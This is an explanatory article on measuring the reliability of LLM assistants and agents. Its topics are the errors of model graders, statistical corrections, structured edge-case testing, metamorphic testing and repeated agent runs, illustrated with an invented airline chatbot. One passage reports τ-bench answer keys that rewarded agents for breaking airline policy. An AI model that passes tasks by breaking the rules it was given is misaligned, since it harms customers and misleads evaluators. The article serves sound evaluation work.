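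A model can grade thousands of conversations in the time a person needs for a few. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, check short science answers against lists of ten required points. It credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so its scores were too generous. Model graders can also be unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one agent 23 times on the same 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour varied between runs, but so did the grading criteria, which a model writes again each time. Testers can remove the variation in criteria by writing them once and reusing them.

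### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

τ-bench tests agents on simulated customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. According to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the work of Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, showed that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors. Some keys listed the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy says it must not cancel. Some tasks were too vague to have one answer, and some involved dates already in the past, which made the requested action impossible.

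A Princeton University leaderboard shows results for 13 agents with and without the 24 flawed tasks. The best score was 58.8% and the average was 44% on all 50 tasks (Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*). On the 26 sound tasks, the best was 83.1% and the average was 62% (Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Removing tasks that agents often fail raises scores even if the answer keys are right, so some of the increase may come from losing hard tasks. But an agent could pass some of the removed tasks only by breaking the rules, so those tasks were not useful measures of its ability. The higher scores are therefore more credible, although the best one has a margin of error of about 14 points because it is based on only 26 tasks.

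The errors had also made the agents look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after each task, how confident it was of having succeeded. They grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its actual success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of answers in group) × |success rate − average confidence|

Suppose an agent is 95% confident about each of five tasks and gets them all right, but a faulty answer key marks two of them wrong. Its measured success rate is 60%, so it appears overconfident by 35 points. Across the 13 agents on the leaderboard, average calibration rose from 0.54 to 0.68 without the faulty tasks, so the typical gap between confidence and measured success shrank from 46 points to 32. Faulty answer keys explain part of the apparent miscalibration, but most of it remains.

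According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, τ-bench's maintainers now mark the original benchmark as outdated and released corrected tasks in March 2026. Comparing an old τ-bench score with a new one therefore requires checking which tasks each covers.

### Finding and repairing wrong keys

τ-bench is not unusual. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined 100 random examples from BIRD, a benchmark that asks models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 48 of them. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) lists errors in a benchmark of office tasks. One key looked for the person with the fewest overdue tasks but left out everyone who had none. Another stored line breaks differently from the prompt, so an agent that copied an email faithfully failed all ten email-sending tasks.

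The quickest way to find such errors is to look at cases where a good system fails. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected a benchmark of questions about long documents by reviewing one system's confident answers that had scored zero. It acknowledges that this leaves the benchmark's overall error rate unknown. The method also can't find errors in the answer key that let wrong answers pass, because it reviews only failures. To estimate how often the key is wrong, testers have to check a random sample that includes passes.

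When an instruction doesn't match its test, editors can change either one. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two revisions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one, editors rewrote instructions to state what the test checks. In the other, editors more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, on the grounds that the rewritten instructions give away part of the answer. For a deployed system, changing the test is usually better, since customers won't rewrite their requests to suit the grader.

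### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Even with a sound key or rubric, a grader misses some failures and flags some good outputs. Let θ be the true failure rate. The grader's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. The flagged outputs consist of the failures it catches and the good outputs it wrongly flags:

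flagged rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose the invented airline's model grader flags 10% of conversations, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 4% of good conversations. The true failure rate is then (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or about 7.9%.

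In a month of 100,000 conversations, that means about 7,900 failures, of which the grader catches 6,300 and misses 1,600. It also flags about 3,700 good conversations, so more than a third of those on the engineers' repair list have nothing wrong with them.

The raw figure of 10% is only about two points too high because the misses and false alarms partly cancel. They cancel to a different extent at other failure rates, and uncorrected figures understate any improvement. At a true rate of 30%, the grader would flag only 27% of conversations. At 2%, it would flag 5.5%, and a perfect assistant would appear to fail 4% of the time.

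The correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate when failures are rare. If the grader flags 6% of good conversations instead of 4%, the same 10% flag rate implies a true failure rate of only 5.4%.

### Where the two rates come from

The airline has to estimate both rates on its own conversations, because a grader that works well on science questions may work badly on fare rules. Staff mark a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. The true-positive rate is the share of conversations staff marked as failures that the grader also flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of conversations staff marked as good that the grader flagged. If staff reviewed only flagged conversations, they would never find the failures that the grader missed.

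A single figure for agreement with people is not enough to judge a grader. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with staff on 92% of the invented airline's conversations but catch no failures. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that compare groups using a model's raw scores. For scores on a scale such as 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers often call "almost perfect". Statistics that use no human labels are even less informative about the grader. In Zhu's experiment, a common measure of internal consistency was 0.52 both for the model's verdicts and for verdicts with no errors.

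A grader's error rates can differ between subgroups. Suppose the invented airline's grader catches only half of the failures in the smaller languages, where the assistant's true failure rate is 33%, and still wrongly flags 4% of good conversations. It would flag about 19% of those conversations. If the airline corrected that figure using the grader's overall error rates, it would calculate a failure rate of 20%, and the service for the passengers who are served worst would look much better than it is. Errors can also concentrate on particular criteria. In Zhu's experiment, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the model's 85 errors. Shen and colleagues group outputs by the grader's confidence and estimate separate rates for each group. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested.

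Estimating the rates separately requires more human marks, and failures are scarce. A random sample of 400 of the invented airline's conversations contains about 32 failures, so the estimated true-positive rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Testers can get more failures by creating them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test that starts with correct records of medical agents' work and inserts one error in each, such as the wrong patient or a dose ten times too large. The test also makes 60 harmless edits, such as adding a zero after the last decimal place, to see whether the grader flags those too. The resulting rates apply to the planted errors, and natural failures may be harder to spot.

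### Testing whether the failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes the decision depends only on whether the failure rate is below a limit. For example, the invented airline might keep its assistant only if it fails in fewer than 10% of conversations. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this that uses a small human-marked sample and a much larger model-marked one. A system passes only if there is strong evidence that its failure rate is below the limit.

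The test first converts the limit into a flagged rate. At a true failure rate of exactly 10%, the airline's grader would flag 0.04 + 0.76 × 0.10, or 11.6%. The test then lowers this figure to allow for chance:

cut-off = L − 1.645 × √( L(1 − L)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/f + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/g )

Here α is the original limit, L is the converted limit, and n is the number of outputs that the model marked. The human-marked sample contains f failures and g good outputs. With the factor 1.645, a system exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of being approved. The first term under the root accounts for ordinary sampling error, and the other two for uncertainty about the grader.

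With 10,000 marks from the model and 400 from humans, the cut-off is 9.6%. The grader flagged 10%, so the invented assistant doesn't pass, even though its estimated failure rate is 7.9%. If the airline knew the grader's rates exactly, the last two terms would be zero, the cut-off would be 11.1%, and the assistant would pass.

More model marks would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would raise the cut-off only to 9.7%. For the assistant to pass at this flagged rate, the airline would need about 640 human marks with the grader, but only about 550 without it. This grader therefore adds more uncertainty than it removes. Feng and colleagues derive the condition for a grader to help, which is essentially that it catches most failures and rarely raises false alarms. A grader that caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable answers would meet this condition. With it,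 400 human marks would estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 1,200 human marks alone.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, the test kept wrongful approvals to about the intended 5%. Its approximations become less accurate when the human-graded sample contains very few failures. Testers also need separate data to choose their grader, just as they need fresh data to confirm a weak subgroup.

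Feng and colleagues found that another method, prediction-powered inference, was usually more likely to approve a system that deserved it. In its basic form, it takes the flagged rate across all conversations and adds the average difference between human and model marks in the human-marked sample. A refined version gives the model's marks less weight when they track the human ones poorly. According to Arawjo, it multiplies the value of each human mark by about

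1 / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human-marked share))

where ρ is the correlation between human and model marks. For the invented airline's grader, ρ² is about 0.47, so 400 human marks would be worth about 720. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse with the same data because it uses the human marks only to learn about the grader, although they are also direct evidence about the assistant. Its advantage is that it shows whether the grader's problem is missed failures or false alarms.

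### Uncertainty from the choice of judge

Many testers skip the human sample and report a model grader's raw score with an ordinary confidence interval. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that such intervals are much too narrow, because another reasonable choice of judge model or grading prompt would have given a different score. His framework, total evaluation error, estimates how much each choice contributes. Leaving out the interactions between them, the variance of the average score is roughly

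item variance / N + prompt variance / V + judge variance / M

for N items, V versions of the prompt and M judges. Messing applied the framework to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with 141 items and three judges. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular items for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, but its effect differed between judges, which added 12.4%. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

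More data makes the overconfidence worse, because it reduces sampling error but not the error from relying on one judge or prompt. Suppose that switching to another judge typically moves the invented airline's flagged rate by 1.5 points. With 400 conversations, sampling error is also 1.5 points, and the two combine to about 2.1. With 10,000 conversations, sampling error falls to 0.3 points, but the total is still about 1.5. Counting only sampling error, the airline would report a standard error one-fifth of the correct size. Messing found the same pattern in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

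Using several judges makes grading more reliable. On the safety benchmark, three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 5%. In Chatbot Arena, averaging also raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated answers on a five-point scale.

But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share. *Taxi* (2026) had four models decide whether each of 2,737 automated software security warnings was real. All four agreed on the wrong answer for 574 of them, about a fifth. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened about 120 times. Nearly half of the shared errors came from one software project, but the excess remained when that project was excluded. Messing also notes that his framework measures how much judges vary, and that finding out which of them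 is right requires human labels or known answers.

### Dividing the work between models and people

The invented airline can't spend 18,000 hours a month on grading, so without a model grader it would never check most of its conversations. A model with fixed instructions also applies the same written criteria to every conversation, while people on a team may come to interpret them differently. The corrections above treat human marks as correct, so any mistake that staff make consistently will carry over into the corrected rate. If two people marked each conversation separately and a third settled disagreements, the airline would at least see where the rubric is unclear.

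A program is often better than either for checking facts that leave a record. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, in which programs first check whether the required change took place. A model then judges only things like the quality of the explanation, and can't overrule a failed check. The verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), and in all 19 mismatches the benchmark failed a case that the experts would have passed. The tasks differed from those in the four benchmarks the team had audited, so this agreement rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier results.

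The invented airline could use the same arrangement. A program would confirm that each promised refund reached the booking system, and a model would check every explanation against the fare rules. Staff would grade a few hundred random conversations each month, plus extra ones in less widely used languages. The airline would then publish the corrected failure rate.

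## Finding and building edge cases

Suppose one in 2,000 of the invented airline's conversations involves a certain kind of unusual booking. A random sample of 400 then has only about an 18% chance of including at least one. Searching past failures for weak subgroups can also miss such bookings, since it starts from requests that passengers have already sent. People have to make up inputs to test the cases that both methods miss.

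Many teams look for edge cases informally. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five people who build applications on language models. One described sessions in which three developers typed in about 100 queries over an hour or two and settled on the system prompt if the results looked good. Such sessions find some faults quickly, but afterwards nobody can say which situations the developers forgot to try.

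### Listing what can vary

A more systematic approach begins with a list of the factors that can vary in use. Makers of driverless cars write such a list when they define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend a car to drive itself. The list typically covers road types, speeds, weather, lighting and geographical area. A car intended for dry city streets has to drive well on them, but it also has to stop safely or hand over control when snow starts to fall. Testers therefore try conditions throughout the domain and just outside it.

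The conditions of use can serve the same purpose for a chatbot. The invented airline's testers can go through the fare rules, because every exception in them is a condition that some booking will meet. They can also get ideas from complaints, though complaints are a poor basis for estimating accuracy. They can ask about hotel bookings or another airline's flights to test just outside the domain. Lee and Kahng report that teams with customer-facing systems use such questions to check whether the system recognises them as out of scope and whether its refusals are informative and consistent.

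Testers should try a few values for each factor, including extremes. If children under two travel on a parent's lap, for example, one test case should involve a child who turns two between the outward and return flights.

Testers also have to write down what the system should do in each case, which is not always to give an answer. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers requests where aims conflict, the people affected legitimately disagree, or essential information is missing. In a pilot with 91 such prompts and four models, the models recognised the difficulty and dealt with it properly in only 13.7% of responses. If a passenger with two bookings writes "cancel my flight", the invented assistant should ask which one. A grader who looks only for a completed cancellation would mark the question as a failure.

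### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose the airline's testers choose five factors with four values each. That gives 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Staff would need about 184 hours to grade them all at the 10.8 minutes per conversation assumed earlier. They could grade the following 16 in under three hours.

| Case (invented airline) | Language | Request | Payment | Travellers | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
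| 1 | English | Change flight | Card | One adult | Nonstop |
| 2 | English | Refund | Points | Child alone | Multi-city |
| 3 | English | Baggage | Card and points | Group | Own connection |
| 4 | English | Seats | Voucher | Adult with infant | Partner airline |
| 5 | Spanish | Change flight | Points | Adult with infant | Own connection |
| 6 | Spanish | Refund | Card | Group | Partner airline |
| 7 | Spanish | Baggage | Voucher | Child alone | Nonstop |
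| 8 | Spanish | Seats | Card and points | One adult | Multi-city |
| 9 | Portuguese | Change flight | Card and points | Child alone | Partner airline |
| 10 | Portuguese | Refund | Voucher | One adult | Own connection |
| 11 | Portuguese | Baggage | Card | Adult with infant | Multi-city |
| 12 | Portuguese | Seats | Points | Group | Nonstop |
| 13 | French | Change flight | Voucher | Group | Multi-city |
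| 14 | French | Refund | Card and points | Adult with infant | Nonstop |
| 15 | French | Baggage | Points | One adult | Partner airline |
| 16 | French | Seats | Card | Child alone | Own connection |

Every pair of values from different factors appears exactly once in this table. There are ten ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 160 pairs. Each conversation contains ten of them, so no table with fewer than 16 conversations could include them all. Software can generate similar tables for factors with different numbers of values and leave out impossible combinations.

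Pairwise testing works well for conventional software because most failures need only one or two conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report that, in 109 cases of faulty medical devices, testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. But Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) put the share of faults that pairwise testing can find at anywhere from 50% to 97%, and describe a medical-device error that required four conditions at once, including that exactly 31 days had passed. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, nobody has yet found a failure that involves more than six factors.

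Testing every pair of values can miss a fault that appears only when three values combine. The invented assistant handles any two of an infant, mixed payment and a partner airline, but fails when one booking has all three. Case 4 has an infant and a partner airline, case 9 has mixed payment and a partner airline, and case 14 has an infant and mixed payment. The assistant would pass all three cases, so the testers would miss the fault. The table contains a quarter of the possible three-way combinations. Covering all of them would take 64 cases, and covering every combination of four values would take 256.

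A table cannot cover a factor that it leaves out. A table without a column for idle time would have missed the fault in Anthropic's programming agent that appeared only after a session had sat idle for over an hour. Testers are also likely to leave out wording. All the evidence about pairs comes from conventional programs, whose behaviour depends on conditions that programmers wrote. A language model may also respond to a typing error or the order of two sentences, so the ceiling of six factors may not apply to it.

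### Three types of behavioural test

Testers can use a scenario table to decide which situations to try, and CheckList, a method from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), to decide what to check. In CheckList, they draw a grid with capabilities as rows, such as understanding negation, names or the order of events, and three types of test as columns. They then try to write at least one test for each cell.

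A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known right answers that test one capability. Testers usually generate the inputs from a template. For the invented airline, the template might be "Please don't cancel my flight to {city}, just move it to {day}". With 20 cities and seven days, this template produces 140 messages, and the assistant passes if it offers a change and cancels nothing.

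In an invariance test, testers change a detail that should not affect the answer, such as the passenger's name in a question about baggage. The assistant passes if it states the same allowance. In a directional expectation test, they make a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, if a passenger adds a second suitcase, the total fee the assistant quotes must not fall.

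Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on programs that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, partly using tweets about airlines. Google's program misclassified 54.2% of sentences like "The food is not poor". Programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Two research models also failed simple negation tests, although they had correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the negated sentences in an ordinary held-out test. Measuring held-out accuracy on negated sentences separately had not revealed the weakness, probably because other words in those sentences indicated the right answer.

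Microsoft's own team then spent about five hours using CheckList on its program, which it had already tested extensively and fixed in response to customer complaints. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many previously unknown bugs. In a second study, 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model built to detect whether two questions meant the same thing.

| Average per participant | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
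|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People found most of the extra bugs with the list of capabilities alone. Adding templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person. Each group had only six people. They rated the severity of their own findings, though a newcomer who rated them again reached nearly identical totals. The failure rates are out of date, since the models date from 2020 or earlier, but trying a written list of capabilities on a current system still takes little effort.

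### Testing without an answer key

Minimum functionality tests require someone to supply the right answers. Invariance and directional tests avoid this because they compare two outputs. They are forms of metamorphic testing, which computer scientists proposed in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates the idea with a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of 4,187 but does know that −4,187 must have the same square.

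To apply the method to the invented assistant, a tester starts with a real question, such as whether a passenger can take a cat in the cabin to Lisbon. A program paraphrases it and sends both versions to the assistant in separate conversations. It then compares the replies and reports a violation if one permits the cat and the other doesn't. With f(x) for the system's output on input x, the rule has the form

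Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs ("x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁") and Rₒ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs ("both give the same decision"). The whole rule is called a metamorphic relation. Once someone has written it, a program can apply it to thousands of ungraded conversations.

A violation shows that at least one of the outputs is wrong, but not which one. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) gave GPT-4o a sentence saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. They told the model to use only that sentence, and it correctly answered "unknown". After a program added random spaces to the text, the model answered "cirque".

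The test also passes if both answers are wrong in the same way. For example, if the invented airline's fare database contained an outdated rule about pets, every paraphrase would get the same wrong reply, and this test would miss the error.

Terragni describes his group's study of metamorphic testing for language models as the most exhaustive so far. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, catalogued 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 561,000 tests on three models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2), using tasks such as answering questions about a passage and rating how positive a text was. On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation, but the rate for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, at 14%.

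The researchers examined 937 of these violations by hand and judged about 62% to be genuine faults and the rest false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Often the program had changed the input too much. For example, it misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile, after which a different answer was reasonable. In other cases the program that compared the outputs was wrong. For example, it treated "son" and "successor" as contradictory descriptions of how Charles II was related to Charles I.

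If the 62% rate held for all violations, about 11% of all tests would have exposed a real fault. This estimate is rough because the researchers checked three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of violation counted as much as common ones.

Repeating a test does not reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 violations nine more times, and 28% recurred on every run. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the genuine ones recurred every time, compared with 46% of those caused by a badly altered input. Rerunning the test does not correct the input, so the false alarm can recur.

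The researchers also had answer keys for the original inputs, so they could see what metamorphic testing missed. The model's original answer was wrong in roughly 37% of the tests, and nearly three-quarters of those wrong answers produced no violation. In another 11% of the tests, the original answer was right but there was still a violation, in some cases because the model had failed on the altered input. An answer key for the original inputs would not have caught those failures. Metamorphic testing is therefore best used alongside graded samples.

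False alarms are rarer when a program can compare the outputs exactly. In a task with only three possible answers, the comparison produced no false alarms. The invented airline could compare only the fees, dates and yes-or-no decisions in two replies. Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their system and track changes in the violation rate.

### Using models to write and search for hard cases

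Language models can write test cases much faster than people can. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, had Claude 4 Sonnet write two kinds of test for 16 short programs with known edge-case faults. Example-based tests list particular inputs with their correct outputs. Property-based tests state a rule that every output must satisfy, and software checks the rule on many generated inputs. Each kind caught the faults in 11 of the 16 programs, and the two together caught them in 13. With so few programs this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the two kinds of test find partly different faults.

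Lee and Kahng built a tool for people who write a model's instructions. A language model reads the current instructions and proposes inputs for which those instructions are ambiguous. When the user marks a response as wrong, the tool prompts them for the reason and generates three similar inputs to test whether that reason applies more widely. It then suggests a change to the instructions and reruns all the stored examples.

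Sixteen people used the tool to write instructions for moderating comments on a campus forum or a restaurant review site. Each also did a similar task with a basic version that required them to invent the test examples themselves. With the full tool, 93 of 179 examples (51.9%) exposed a failure at least once, compared with 23 of 86 (26.7%) with the basic version. Some of the 93 probably reflect the same faults, because the tool generates close variants of inputs that have failed.

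The finished instructions provide better evidence that the tool helped. Lee and Kahng applied them to 20 real comments and compared the model's decisions with each participant's. The average F1 score, which combines the share of problem comments caught with the share of flagged comments that were really problems, was 0.69 with the full tool and 0.56 with the basic one. The full tool also suggested wording for the instructions, so we can't attribute the improvement to the test examples alone.

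Another approach is to train a model to find failures. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, did this for models that answer questions about pictures. A questioner model writes questions about a photograph, the model under test answers them, and a third model judges whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, the questioner learns to ask questions that the other model gets wrong. Its reward for a question is

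reward = a × (new meaning + rare opening) × valid × wrong − b × (1 − valid)

The terms "valid" and "wrong" are each 1 or 0, and a and b are fixed weights. A question earns a positive reward only if it is clear, it can be answered from the picture, and the model under test gets it wrong. The reward is larger if the question differs in meaning from those the model has already got wrong on that picture, and if few earlier questions began with the same words.

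Training the questioner on 1,000 photographs raised the share of its valid questions that were answered wrongly from 32.2% to 47.6%. When Jain and colleagues removed both rewards for variety, the share rose to 66.7%, because the questioner kept using a few types of question that produced wrong answers, such as "How many...". The test set with the highest failure rate was therefore the most repetitive, and it covered 108 skills, compared with 126 for the varied set. Judging test writers by the number of failures they find gives them the same incentive to repeat the kinds of question that work.

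These failure rates depend on an automatic judge whose verdicts matched people's only 75% of the time. The models tested were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The same questioner had a success rate of only 29.4% against the largest of them, though a larger questioner reached 39.0%.

### Counting activated neurons

Testers would also like to know when they have tested enough. Software engineers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run, and researchers have looked for an equivalent in neural networks. These networks consist of many small units, called neurons, each of which computes a number from its inputs. In its simplest form,

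neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test input / all neurons

The hope is that a test set that activates more neurons explores more of the model's behaviour and so exposes more faults.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, examined seven coverage measures on language models. The newest model was Llama 2, from 2023. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly and made two altered copies of each. One had small changes, such as a misspelling, that left the model's answer the same, and the other had small changes that made the answer wrong. If coverage tracked faults, adding the copies that caused errors should have raised it much more than adding the harmless ones. The difference was only 0.32%, so nearly all the increase came from adding new inputs of any kind. With a low threshold, the original inputs had already activated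 every neuron in one model, so the copies that caused errors could not raise coverage any further.

Neuron coverage worked better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied test sets with sets made from slightly altered copies of a few inputs, and coverage correctly ranked the varied sets higher in 26 of 33 configurations. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests increased the number of inputs that caused errors by less than 5%. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a test set will find faults. Measuring it also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model, like the invented airline, seldom has.

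### From constructed cases to failures in use

Constructed cases show where a system fails, but they don't measure how often it fails in use. If the invented assistant fails four of the 16 cases in the scenario table, that 25% failure rate isn't comparable with its 8% rate on real traffic, because a quarter of the cases involve a child travelling alone and hardly any real conversations do.

Lee and Kahng's simulations show how strongly the failure rate depends on how testers choose inputs. They used fixed rules to represent four moderation policies and counted how often a model's decisions broke them. When another model wrote typical comments, 3.1% exposed a failure, compared with 49.7% when it tried to make the moderator fail and 63.5% when it looked for comments that the instructions left ambiguous. None of these would be the failure rate on a real forum, because real users don't write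 comments in any of these three ways.

To estimate how often a known fault occurs in use, testers need to know how common its conditions are:

failures per month = conversations that meet the conditions × failure rate under those conditions

Suppose the invented airline's testers discover the problem with bookings that combine infants, mixed payment and partner airlines. They write 50 messages about such bookings, and the assistant fails on 30, or 60%. At that rate, the airline can expect about 24 failures a month if its booking records show 40 such conversations a month, and about 600 if they show 1,000. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but 600 failures a month would probably move the repair to the top of the engineers' list.

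The 60% is uncertain because the testers' messages may be clearer or more confusing than passengers' messages. There are only 40 real conversations a month, so staff could read them all and replace the estimate with the observed rate.

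## Repeating runs and introducing faults to test AI agents

The invented assistant may handle an edge case correctly in a test but get it wrong when a passenger later raises the same case. The risk is greater when the assistant acts as an agent, because a failed run can issue a wrong refund or cancel a booking. Testers therefore run the same task several times. They also introduce faults, such as a booking system that stops responding, to see whether the agent handles them correctly.

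### Why the same task can succeed and then fail

A language model often produces different text from the same input, even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most probable next word. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which explains that servers process many customers' requests in batches whose size varies with the load. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it goes, the totals then differ very slightly, which is enough to change the choice between two almost equally probable words.

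A small difference between two runs of an agent can grow, because each action depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a passenger asks the invented assistant to move a flight and refund a seat fee. In one run, it refunds the fee and then moves the flight. In another, it moves the flight first, finds that the booking no longer shows the old seat, and reports that there is nothing to refund. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines such changes of plan as a cause of unreliability, along with ambiguous instructions and randomness in the model and its environment. Setting the temperature to zero addresses only part of the randomness.

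### Success at least once and success every time

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish two measures of repeated success. One, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

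pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, at least one of five runs succeeds 99.999% of the time, but all five succeed only 59% of the time. The first figure is useful to a programmer who can check five attempts and keep one that works. The second is more relevant to the invented airline, where five passengers with the same problem get one attempt each.

Testers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs, and raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k on average. A better estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If a task succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate is 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power would give 33%.

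The 59% also assumes that every task has the same 90% chance of success. An agent could average 90% in a very different way:

| Agent with 90% average success | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 99.999% | 59% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 90% | 90% |

Most agents fall between the two. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, runs of a task are independent only given that task's success rate. When testers don't know that rate, a failure is evidence that the task is hard for this agent and that the next run will probably fail too. Multiplying the average success rate by itself doesn't account for this dependence.

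*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of each of 87 tasks, in which 19.3% of individual runs succeeded. If every task had that same chance of success on each run, all five runs would succeed on about 0.03% of tasks. The actual figure was 13.8%, or 12 tasks. Another 12 tasks had both successful and failed runs.

A stable average can hide variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a programming agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

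Repeated runs can also share a cause of failure. Ruby on Rails (2026), a web-software project, gave 17 models three attempts at each of its programming tasks. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task that resembled a report from a security test, while Fable 5.1 read the same report and fixed every problem in it. A shared cause can also be temporary. If the invented airline does all five runs on an afternoon when its booking system is slow, they may all fail because of a problem that is gone by evening. Spreading the runs over several days makes a temporary problem less likely to distort the result.

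Suppose, as before, that the invented assistant always gets 90% of conversations right, always gets 6% wrong, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 4%. Its average success rate is 92%. If each run had an independent 92% chance of success, all five runs would succeed on 66% of conversations, but the actual figure is 90%. Five attempts would produce at least one success on only 94% of conversations, so telling passengers to try again would help very few of them. Caciolai and colleagues found something similar in their non-English tests. For most agents, the same tasks failed every time, and extra attempts did not close the gap.

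### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions, which they measured with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | How testers obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs have the same outcome, take similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same | Run each task five times |
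| Robustness | Accuracy under disturbance, as a share of normal accuracy | Inject faults, alter tool formats, reword requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Ask the agent for a confidence score after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Have a model examine the record of each run |

With T tasks, and p̂ the share of a task's runs that succeed,

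outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

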